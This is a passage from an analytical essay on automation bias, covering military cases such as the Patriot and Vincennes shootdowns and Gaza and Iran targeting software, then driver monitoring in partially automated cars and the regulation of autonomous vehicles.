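The numbers made good judgement harder still. Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days and nine engagements of real ballistic missiles, all of them probably successful. The two wrong shots can therefore look rare or common:

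- 2 wrong shots in 41,000 friendly flights is about 1 in 20,500.
- 2 wrong shots in 11 engagements is 18%.

Crews would rarely see the system mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. But there were over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a tiny error rate per flight meant that a large share of the system's targets were wrong. When the screen shows a missile, that share is a better guide than the error rate per flight to how much a crew should doubt it.

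The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operation "largely automatic", while the British inquiry describes a crew deciding to fire at the Tornado. The accounts are compatible if the crew's decision amounted to accepting the computer's assessment. Hawley writes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Tornado case supports this, because although the crew had a real choice, their training, rules and screen all favored firing.

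### The Vincennes: correct data, wrong conclusion

In the Patriot cases, people failed to correct the machine's error. In the Vincennes case, the crew of the American cruiser made the error themselves when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had the aircraft's altitude and speed largely right.

The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, and concluded that a fighter was descending towards them. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire two missiles when the airliner was nine miles away.

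The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. Crew members had been warned that an Iranian F-14 might be approaching, and they apparently misread the data as confirming it.

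*The Vicennes incident* examines another possible cause. Aegis gave every aircraft a track number, and someone may have confused the airliner's with that of another aircraft nearby. An operator who made this mistake would have read the other aircraft's altitude as the airliner's. The consoles also didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to work that out by comparing successive altitude readings.

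In the press account of the investigation, the crew misunderstood the data from Aegis. Kahn and colleagues go further and treat the case as algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its output. Misreading data is different from distrusting it, so training the crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped them read it.

People were still the weak part of the system that day. Someone who had calmly read the altitude twice would have known that the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft was not joining the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. By that account, Rogers wanted proof that the aircraft was harmless, which is hard to get for an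 airliner in the middle of a battle.

Aegis might still have fired on the airliner if it had been running automatically. That would have depended on the limits its crew had set, and an unidentified aircraft flying towards a warship might well have fallen within them.

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that designers share the blame in both cases. It traces military accidents to how armed forces buy and develop software. Its examples include the Vincennes, the Patriots and the destroyer USS John McCain, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the McCain's crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

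Crews still make such mistakes with newer equipment. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one, whose crew ejected, and missing the other. Houthi forces in Yemen had just launched drones and missiles at the ships, earlier than the crew expected, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that Navy investigators concluded the incident was entirely avoidable and found that the captain had "low situational awareness", which the team in the ship's command centre could not help him regain.

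### Software that recommends targets in Gaza

Targeting software searches intelligence for people or buildings that might be military targets and reports them to analysts and commanders, but doesn't fire on them. The analysts and commanders may have hours or days to check, which in principle puts them in a much better position than the Patriot crew. How well they use that time depends largely on how many targets commanders want.

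In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on Lavender, a system that rated how likely men in Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, described its use early in the war. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the army knew that about 10% of the system's identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

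If this is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of error. It would remove a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian who shared a fighter's name or had a fighter's old phone. At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 names would include about 3,700 mistakes.

The Israeli military denied this account. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

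The claim that people had only seconds to decide is "likely incorrect", according to Kahn and colleagues, who cite later reporting in The Washington Post. They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because neither the officers nor the military has published records of how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected.

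If Kahn and colleagues are right, this moves responsibility up to commanders but doesn't remove the risk. An analyst who accepts a name because the software suggested it is showing automation bias, but training analysts to be more sceptical would change little if they are following a policy, set by commanders, of approving every name above a certain score.

The time pressure was also partly a choice. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 minutes each would take about 12,300 hours, or six months' full-time work for 12 people. An army can spare 12 people for that, although some targets would have moved before they finished. Adding operators to a Patriot crew, however, doesn't give it more time to decide.

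### Iran and the school in Minab

The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which combines data from many sources to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting team of over 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. The software saves a lot of work, but far fewer people may look at each target, and some of the missing staff might have noticed mistakes.

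The United States used Maven extensively in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, but the rate alone doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets, because many teams work at once and planners may have examined some targets long before.

One American strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026).

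These are different failures, and only the last would be automation bias. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful analyst who checked the target against the same records would have found no discrepancy. Catching the error would have required a recent image or a source on the ground. If people ignored warnings, the correct information existed and the failure was in how the military passed it on or acted on it.

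The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by 26 November 2026. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The public evidence doesn't establish whether software proposed the school as a target, who approved it or how long they took. Minab is therefore a reason to ask for records that would show this, but it isn't yet evidence of how well people check a machine's proposals.

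### Sharkey's case for deliberation

The roboticist Noel Sharkey, a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, has argued that it matters less whether a person is somewhere in the process than whether that person has to think. In *Staying in the Loop* (2016), Sharkey distinguishes five levels of human control over attacks:

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
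| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The standard to aim for |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks it without a person | Unacceptable |

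Many policies would accept level 3, because the weapon cannot attack without human approval. Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias. His argument relies on the distinction in psychology between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking tends to suppress doubt, look for confirmation and ignore missing evidence. Someone who receives a finished proposal and an "approve" button can easily respond without any slow thinking.

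Level 1 therefore requires the commander to understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack, have enough time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom it might harm, and be able to stop it quickly. These conditions resemble some accounts of meaningful human control.

The Vincennes shooting shows why these conditions are needed. Aegis proposed no target and the captain made the decision himself, so the shooting looks like level 1. It still was not proper human control by Sharkey's standard, because the captain had little time and a false picture of the situation.

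One objection is that air defence can rarely meet the conditions. Hawley, who is very critical of how the Army used Patriot, still thinks a near-autonomous mode is necessary against a large missile attack, because operators who had to approve every shot could not keep up. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says there was often too little time to get permission against a ballistic missile, so the decision effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody learned what harm the delay would have done.

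Approval can also make decisions worse, because a person who sometimes stops wrong shots will sometimes stop right ones. Take Patriot's record of two wrong shots and nine right ones, and ignore the delay. Suppose that a checker stops a share *c* of the wrong shots and a share *b* of the right ones. The checker does more good than harm if:

2 × *c* × harm of hitting a friendly aircraft > 9 × *b* × harm of letting a missile through

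If stopping a right shot does as much harm as allowing a wrong one, the checker must be at least 4.5 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one. A checker who stops 10% of right shots, for example, must stop more than 45% of wrong ones to prevent more harm than they cause. A crew with a working link to headquarters might manage that, but a crew relying on the same symbol as the computer probably would not. In that case, certifying the weapon's performance in advance might protect aircraft better than asking for the crew's approval.

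Sharkey partly avoids the objection by treating defensive weapons that react to incoming missiles and shells as a separate category. The exception makes sense for a gun that shoots at mortar rounds, but Patriot was also defending against missiles when it killed three airmen. A system belongs in that category only if it can reliably distinguish a missile from an aircraft with people in it.

Sharkey's case is much stronger for planned attacks on buildings and named people. The target usually isn't about to harm anyone within a minute, analysts can consult sources that the software did not use, and a wrong decision can kill a family or the children in a school. Yet the definitions of autonomous weapons used in Washington and Geneva generally exclude targeting software, because a person chooses the target before any weapon is launched. Both sets of rules depend on the person making a real choice,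 but neither requires armed forces to record how long the decision took or how often the person rejected a target.

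## Whether monitoring, training and design can keep operators attentive

Carmakers can try to keep drivers attentive by building cars that monitor them and warn them when they stop watching the road. Many cars already do this, and the warnings affect what drivers do with their hands and eyes. It is much less clear that the warnings leave drivers ready to act when the automation fails. The same doubt applies to the training and displays that researchers have proposed for weapons crews.

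### How a car monitors its driver

A driver monitoring system needs a sensor, a rule for deciding that the driver is inattentive, and a response. The simplest sensor measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. Hands usually turn the wheel slightly, so if the sensor detects no torque for a while, the system counts the driver's hands as off the wheel. But a hand resting lightly on the wheel may produce no torque, and a knee or a weight attached to the rim may produce enough to pass for a hand.

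A camera gives more direct evidence. Software uses the image to estimate where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, then assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, a mirror, the central screen or the driver's lap. Because the zone depends only on direction, looking at a phone held at the top of the wheel can count as looking at the road.

If the system decides that the driver is inattentive, it usually begins with a mild warning, so as not to annoy or startle anyone, and then escalates. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, describe the sequence in a 2020 Tesla Model 3, whose Autopilot then relied on torque alone:

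1. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appears on the central screen, and a blue light flashes.
2. The icon turns red, the light flashes faster and the car sounds a tone.
3. The car sounds two tones.
4. The car sounds a continuous tone and slows down, and the driver can't use Autopilot again for the rest of the trip. This is called a lockout.

The first stage could last about 15 seconds and the second about 10. A car going 70 miles an hour travels almost 800 metres in those 25 seconds.

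### Timers that reset and timers that accumulate

A camera-based system also needs a rule for how long a driver may look away. In the two fatal Ford crashes, the car allowed five continuous seconds, and a brief glance at the road restarted the count. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) describes limits of three to four seconds for a single look away and 10 seconds in total within any 30-second period.

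Suppose a driver typing an address looks at the screen for 2 seconds, at the road for half a second, and so on:

| Time | Driver looks at | Resetting timer at the end | Accumulating timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 s | Screen | 2 s | 2 s |
| 2–2.5 s | Road | 0 s | 2 s |
| 2.5–4.5 s | Screen | 2 s | 4 s |
| 4.5–5 s | Road | 0 s | 4 s |
| 5–7 s | Screen | 2 s | 6 s |
| 7–7.5 s | Road | 0 s | 6 s |
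| 7.5–9.5 s | Screen | 2 s | 8 s |
| 9.5–10 s | Road | 0 s | 8 s |
| 10–12 s | Screen | 2 s | 10 s: warning |

The resetting timer never gets past 2 seconds, so this driver could look away for 80% of the journey without a warning. The accumulating timer triggers a warning after 12 seconds.

An accumulating timer also has to reset. According to the NTSB, the October 2025 version of Euro NCAP's protocol required a two-second look at the road for a reset. The July 2026 version requires a look long enough for the driver to "fully interpret the road situation", and laboratories test the reset time the carmaker declares. A driver who learned a two-second rule could avoid warnings by repeatedly looking away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for 2, which would mean looking away 59% of the time. That is still much safer than the pattern in the table, because a two-second look gives the driver a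 fair chance of noticing that the traffic ahead has stopped.

The San Antonio driver would probably have set off an accumulating timer, but he had already ignored two warnings and might have ignored another.

### What drivers do about the warnings

The Tesla sequence comes from the study described earlier, in which 14 people borrowed a car for a month and learned to respond to the first warning before it escalated. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers stopped about two-thirds of the warnings by nudging the steering wheel, occasionally with a knee, and another 14% by turning a small scroll wheel on it. In the fourth week, drivers took nearly three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel, about as long as in the first, but they took it away again about a second sooner. In the periods around initial warnings, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over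 the month.

The warnings sometimes drew attention away from the road. The first one was silent and appeared on the central screen, so drivers had to look there to read it. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before this warning and 56% of the time while it was showing. In about half of the cases the researchers could code, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, as Tesla requires, when the warning began.

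Lockouts may have worked better, since there were nine in the first week and one in the fourth. But only four drivers were locked out, and one of them had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so this is mostly evidence about one person. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, sometimes within two seconds.

The study had no comparison group without warnings, so it can't show how attentive the drivers would otherwise have been. It does show that they learned what the system measured. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that. A camera should teach drivers to look at the road, which is a more useful habit than nudging the wheel.

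Most drivers seem to accept strict warnings, although the warnings could also irritate them. In an IIHS survey of owners reported by Torque News, the vast majority of those who had received reminders found them helpful and said they felt safer with them. Only a slim majority of the Autopilot and Super Cruise owners who had been through a lockout called it irritating.

### How IIHS and Euro NCAP test the monitoring

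IIHS rates how well a partial automation system keeps drivers involved. To earn the top rating, "good", the system must monitor both gaze and hands, give visual and audible warnings, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. Drivers must start or confirm every automated lane change. The system must not work above 80 mph or with automatic emergency braking switched off.

According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, engineers test driver monitoring by blocking the camera, obscuring the driver's face, looking down and taking their hands off the wheel. When testing hands-free systems, they also hold a foam block about the size of a phone.

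IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* rates the safeguards in 14 systems from model years 2021 to 2024. It rates none as good, Lexus's Teammate as acceptable, systems from General Motors and Nissan as marginal, and the other 11 as poor.

Two Ford systems, including BlueCruise, were rated "acceptable" for monitoring, the highest rating any system received, and BlueCruise's reminders were rated "good". Yet in the same model of car as the one rated, BlueCruise classified both drivers as attentive just before the fatal crashes of 2024. BlueCruise's overall rating is poor for other reasons, including that drivers can use it with emergency braking switched off.

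Euro NCAP assesses whether a car's demands on the driver keep pace with its abilities. Its *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026) scores assistance and driver engagement separately, each out of 100, and counts the lower score. A car with 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement gets 60, so its maker can't raise that result by improving assistance alone. Euro NCAP then adds a separate score for how the car copes with emergencies, such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

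Monitoring makes up only 25 of the 100 engagement points. Others depend on the manual, the displays, how the car responds when the driver steers, and the system's name, which earns nothing if it includes "auto" or "pilot". Sensors that rely on torque alone earn no points for monitoring hands. Carmakers can earn bonus points if the system locks drivers out after three distractions within 30 minutes. This rule might have stopped the San Antonio driver from using BlueCruise if he had driven earlier as he did in his last half-minute.

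However, when the automation is on, Euro NCAP lets cars wait up to 4.5 seconds before warning the driver, instead of 3. Carmakers must keep the 3-second limit in at least one type of situation where attention is critical, such as complex traffic. This concession is questionable because drivers tend to look away more under partial automation.

Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), carmakers submit a dossier on their monitoring, and laboratories check a random selection of its claims. The procedure distinguishes "owl" movements, where the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, where mainly the eyes move. The test driver looks at a chosen spot, such as the passenger footwell, while wearing something that partly hides the face or eyes. For a single long look, the warning must come within 0.2 seconds of the required time.

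These tests are ordinary performance standards. They can show that a camera detects a staged glance, but not that a driver the camera rates as attentive is ready to brake. They also leave out some difficult cases. The July 2026 protocol covers a phone held in front of the windscreen to the left or right, but not in the central part of the driver's view, where a phone is hardest for the camera to distinguish from the road.

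The two programmes can disagree sharply. Euro NCAP gave the Mercedes-Benz C-Class its highest grade, "very good", praising its control of speed and steering. IIHS rates the system in the 2022–23 C-Class as poor, partly because of its attention reminders. The equipment may differ between Europe and the United States, but the programmes also reward different things. IIHS more directly assesses whether the car keeps its driver involved, though neither rating measures how often drivers using each system crash.

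Awan (2025) reported that the Kia EV3, Porsche Macan, Renault 5 and Toyota bZ4X also earned "very good" in Euro NCAP's 2025 tests, while the Tesla Model S and Volvo EX30 did worse. Since January 2026, driver monitoring has also counted for more in Euro NCAP's main star rating. Auto Express reports that distraction and drowsiness warnings are now worth 25 points, up from 2.

### What the safety board recommended in 2026

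European law requires cars to warn distracted drivers, whether or not the automation is on. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The United States had no equivalent standard when the NTSB published its report on the Ford crashes in March 2026.

In letters sent that April, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require monitoring in all new cars capable of partial automation. The board said the monitoring should warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over a long period, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and time its warnings to minimize how long drivers look away. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, to require automatic emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding.

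The NTSB requested replies within 90 days, but it can't compel NHTSA or Ford to follow its recommendations. In 2020, it had already asked NHTSA to develop standards for driver monitoring with SAE International. The NTSB reports that SAE showed little interest and that NHTSA continued the research alone. NHTSA told the NTSB in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to write the standards itself, and presented initial results that November. NHTSA had not made regulatory progress by the time of the crash report.

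The recommended changes would fix the faults the two crashes exposed. A car with them would be much better at detecting when its driver isn't looking at the road.

### Drivers who watched and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) tested how drivers respond when they are watching the road. In three test-track experiments, 106 people supervised highly reliable automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene.

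Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed into an object they were looking at. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities did not prevent these crashes. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to the drivers' expectations. These drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. In terms of situational awareness, they perceived the hazard but predicted the wrong outcome. A gaze-tracking camera would not have distinguished them from drivers who were about to brake.

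A test track may exaggerate the problem. People may assume that researchers won't let them come to harm, and driving over a garbage bag isn't always a mistake. Some drivers without automation would presumably also hit an obstacle that appeared suddenly. But the test may also understate the problem, because half an hour is a short time to learn to trust a car, and owners may drive for months without needing to intervene.

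Monitoring may still be useful despite this result. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers did not crash in this way, and a driver who never looks up has almost no chance of avoiding an obstacle that the car has missed. But the experiment shows that checking whether drivers' eyes are on the road cannot prove that they are supervising the car, and UN Regulation 171 and the 2026 recommendations both rely mainly on checks of that kind.

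### Giving the driver something to do

Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either make automation that doesn't rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to act. One way to make that clear is shared steering, in which a motor nudges the wheel towards the right path while the driver keeps steering. The driver can feel which way the motor is turning the wheel and can easily overrule it.

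In *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?* (2015), Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter compared versions of shared steering in a simulator. Continuous guidance helped 32 drivers stay closer to the middle of the lane than when they steered unaided, but they briefly steered worse when the researchers switched it off without warning. Guidance that came on only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the centre helped less but had no such after-effect. Even shared steering can therefore make drivers a little dependent, though when it fails they have far less to take over than if the car had been steering itself.

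IIHS and Euro NCAP both reward cars that let the driver steer while lane-centring is on. Euro NCAP's testers swerve slightly within the lane, as if around a pothole, and measure how hard they have to turn the wheel. But letting drivers steer does not give them a reason to do so, and drivers in the field trials became more distracted when using Volvo's Pilot Assist, which IIHS rates as good on this measure.

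Automation could also periodically hand the work back to the operator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), using a flight simulation in which software monitored the engine gauges. People caught few of the software's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the gauges themselves for 10 minutes. After the software took over again, they caught significantly more failures than people who had not done so. The method suits control rooms better than motorways, because every return of control to a driver is a risky takeover. A car could reduce the risk by handing back control only on quiet stretches of road.

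Designers can also show operators how confident the machine is. Helldin and colleagues (2013) had 59 drivers supervise a simulated automated car in snow, and gave one group a continuous display of the car's uncertainty about its ability to drive itself. Drivers with the display took over faster when necessary, even though they spent more time looking away from the road. They trusted the car less overall but seemed better at judging when to worry. This suggests that such displays could help when conditions worsen gradually, as in snow or fog. A display can't help when the car's confidence is high but mistaken, or when the car hasn't detected a stopped vehicle.

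In a more radical design, which Cabrall and colleagues (2018) call backup automation, the person drives and the car takes over when the person is distracted. De Winter and colleagues built versions of it for a simulator experiment with 91 people. They suggest not telling drivers when the backup is active, so that drivers are less likely to rely on it. Drivers would still eventually notice that the car takes over, and some might come to rely on it. But people would be driving, which they do fairly well, and software would do the monitoring.

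### Training and relieving weapons crews

Eye-tracking would have done little to prevent the mistakes of the Patriot crews in 2003 or the crew of the Vincennes, who were already watching their screens. But unlike carmakers, armed forces can choose their operators, train them for months and replace them in the middle of a watch.

Rest breaks are the simplest way to keep operators attentive. Observers in Mackworth's clock-watching test recovered completely after a half-hour break. European aviation rules normally limit airport security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images. On that schedule, an air-defence battery would need three trained people to keep two screens staffed. The incoming operator also has to learn the current picture, so a handover during an attack could do more harm than good. Breaks aren't much help to a driver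 alone in a car, who would have to stop to take one.

The Patriot crews had not practised on false alarms. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested similar practice in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had met wrong diagnoses during training later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly than the others, but still not thoroughly enough to remove the risk of accepting a wrong diagnosis.

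Crews could also practise during real watches. People miss more targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that imitated baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Airports therefore insert images of fictitious weapons among those of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. An air-defence console could similarly insert simulated misidentifications. A crew might dismiss a real missile as another test, so this would be safer on quiet watches than in combat.

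Adding a second crew member may do little to prevent errors. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with people working alone on a simulated flight task. The pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the computer failed to report and to follow its wrong advice. Like the two Patriot batteries, two people who read the same screen can share its mistakes. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but did not reduce the number of events they missed.

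An interface can make a check more independent by withholding the computer's answer until the operator has given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people who made decisions with an AI's help. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than simply explaining its advice did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that operators under pressure would look for ways to avoid them.

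In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft identification task, participants gave their own answer before seeing advice, and some still changed right answers to wrong ones. Answering first also works only if the operator has a separate source of information, which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked.

Analysts who review proposed targets for a planned strike often have time to assess the evidence themselves. Their software could show them the underlying intelligence and its date, and require them to record a judgment before it reveals its own score. Commanders could also insert known errors among the proposed targets and measure how many each analyst catches.

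## Regulating without relying on a watchful human

Monitoring, training and better displays make supervisors somewhat more reliable, but regulators can also ask for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's attention. They can approve a machine in stages, certify it for a narrow setting, or limit where and for how long it operates. They can also keep the supervisor but require proof that the supervision works. Someone or something still has to recognise the context in which the machine is operating, but often at a different time or from a different place.

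### Approving cars in stages, as with drugs

London and Danks would regulate autonomous vehicles much as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In both fields, they argue, nobody knows exactly when or why a new product works, or which features of its surroundings matter. Their regulator would approve an "ensemble": the hardware, the software, and the developers' explicit assumptions about where the vehicle will drive, what it will meet there and how it should respond. Approval would take several stages:

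1. **Early testing.** Developers use simulations and closed tracks to find the conditions in which the vehicle begins to fail, and build a model that predicts them.
2. **Transitional testing.** The vehicle drives on real roads under close monitoring, first in ideal conditions and then in harder ones. Testers seek out particular situations instead of simply accumulating miles.
3. **Confirmatory testing.** The vehicle works in its intended area while engineers measure how reliably it recognises and handles what it meets.
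4. **Limited approval and surveillance.** The regulator allows sales only for the contexts in which the vehicle met its benchmarks, keeps collecting data and can order changes.

Developers would thus do part of the context recognition in advance by working out which situations the vehicle will meet, and the vehicle would have to tell those situations apart on the road. To check both, the regulator could demand all the data from design and testing, including trade secrets, which it would keep confidential. It would be useful to measure how often the vehicle meets a situation that the developers' model did not predict, since London and Danks expect such surprises to accompany failures. If a test truck meets an unpredicted situation every 500 miles, the model probably isn't ready, even if the truck has never crashed.

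The scheme still relies on a watchful human on the road, because confirmatory testing begins under the supervision of trained engineers. They log each intervention so that others can trace the cause. Paid supervisors can be inattentive, as in Tempe, where the one in Uber's test car was watching a television show. Engineers who work short shifts in pairs should do better, but they would still be watching for rare mistakes, and their logs would omit any they missed.

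London and Danks openly acknowledge an ethical problem with testing on public roads, which is that a cyclist who meets a test vehicle hasn't agreed to take part, while a patient in a drug trial can give informed consent. They reply that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, because no laboratory can reproduce every context, and that a regulator with the power to halt the experiment is better than the existing system. This is a good argument for having such a regulator, but the cyclist still has no choice about taking part.

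They also expect the scheme to slow some development and to intrude more on companies than current regulation does. They think the safety benefits probably outweigh these drawbacks, since a buyer can't judge a vehicle's reliability as easily as a phone's and a failure can kill. They expect political trouble because the burden would fall on a few developers while the benefits would be spread across the public. Those developers might also gain too much influence over the regulator.

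Software updates are another difficulty. A pill's ingredients stay the same after approval, but a car's software may change every few weeks, and London and Danks want a new evaluation whenever any part of the ensemble changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the Netherlands has suggested a lighter approach to AI in cars, in which authorities would audit how a company manages its data, models and changes without having to approve each updated model again. This is more practical, but a company can follow a sound process and still release a bad update.

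The last stage also needs good data from the road. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew its crash-reporting requirement for another three years, with a lighter burden on companies and a focus on safety-critical information. Staged approval would also require records of the cars' mileage and driving conditions.

### Driverless cars in a bounded area

Robotaxi companies already work within bounded areas that they choose, and the car has to recognise the situations it meets there. With nobody in the driver's seat, the crash rate doesn't depend on a driver's attention, so it is much easier to interpret than the crash rate of a Level 2 car.

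In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, compared its cars with human drivers, using 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, but such crashes are rare, so the plausible range is wide, from 39% to 99%.

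Deaths are rarer still. If fatal crashes happen at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies this reasoning to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was safer than average. A large fleet can drive that far within a few years, but its software will have changed many times by then.

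The cars can also perform well on average but handle a particular situation badly. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars after some drove past stopped school buses, which American drivers must wait for. School buses are common in the areas where Waymo operates, so drawing the boundaries of those areas carefully would not have prevented this.

Even stopping safely can depend on context. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over, because its software had misjudged the kind of collision. Pulling over is usually the right response to a minor crash, but a human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car.

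### What the new UN rules ask for

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for self-driving cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), these cars must drive at least as well as a competent human and pose no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must have an audited system for managing safety throughout the technology's life, and must monitor and report how their cars perform after sale. The cars must also record safety data.

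The rules consist of a global technical regulation, for countries such as the United States and China that write their own national rules, and UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's approvals. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185. It therefore can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and objections from more than a fifth of the participating countries would still block it.

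Both texts are based on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts relied more on this argument, safety management and later monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The drafters have in effect accepted much of London and Danks's objection to fixed tests. Manufacturers must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

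The weakness is that the manufacturer writes the argument and an official has to find any flaws in it. Finding them is harder when a single AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing the manoeuvre. Japan has warned that it can be difficult to see how such "end-to-end" systems decide, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of a crash. Britain has found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises both countries' papers from a meeting in October 2026.

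Monitoring may reveal problems before anyone is hurt. The European Commission tested warning measures on recordings of ordinary driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead would rank a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. But the drivers were human, and a robotaxi that kept a perfect distance would score well on this measure even if it ignored school buses.

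### Remote staff who answer the car's questions

Driverless services still employ people to help the cars. A British paper for the UN working group, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, distinguishes four kinds of remote support:

- Remote termination disables the automation until somebody lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management means observing the cars without driving them.
- Remote assistance gives the car information while it continues to drive itself.
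- Remote driving puts a distant person in control of the car.

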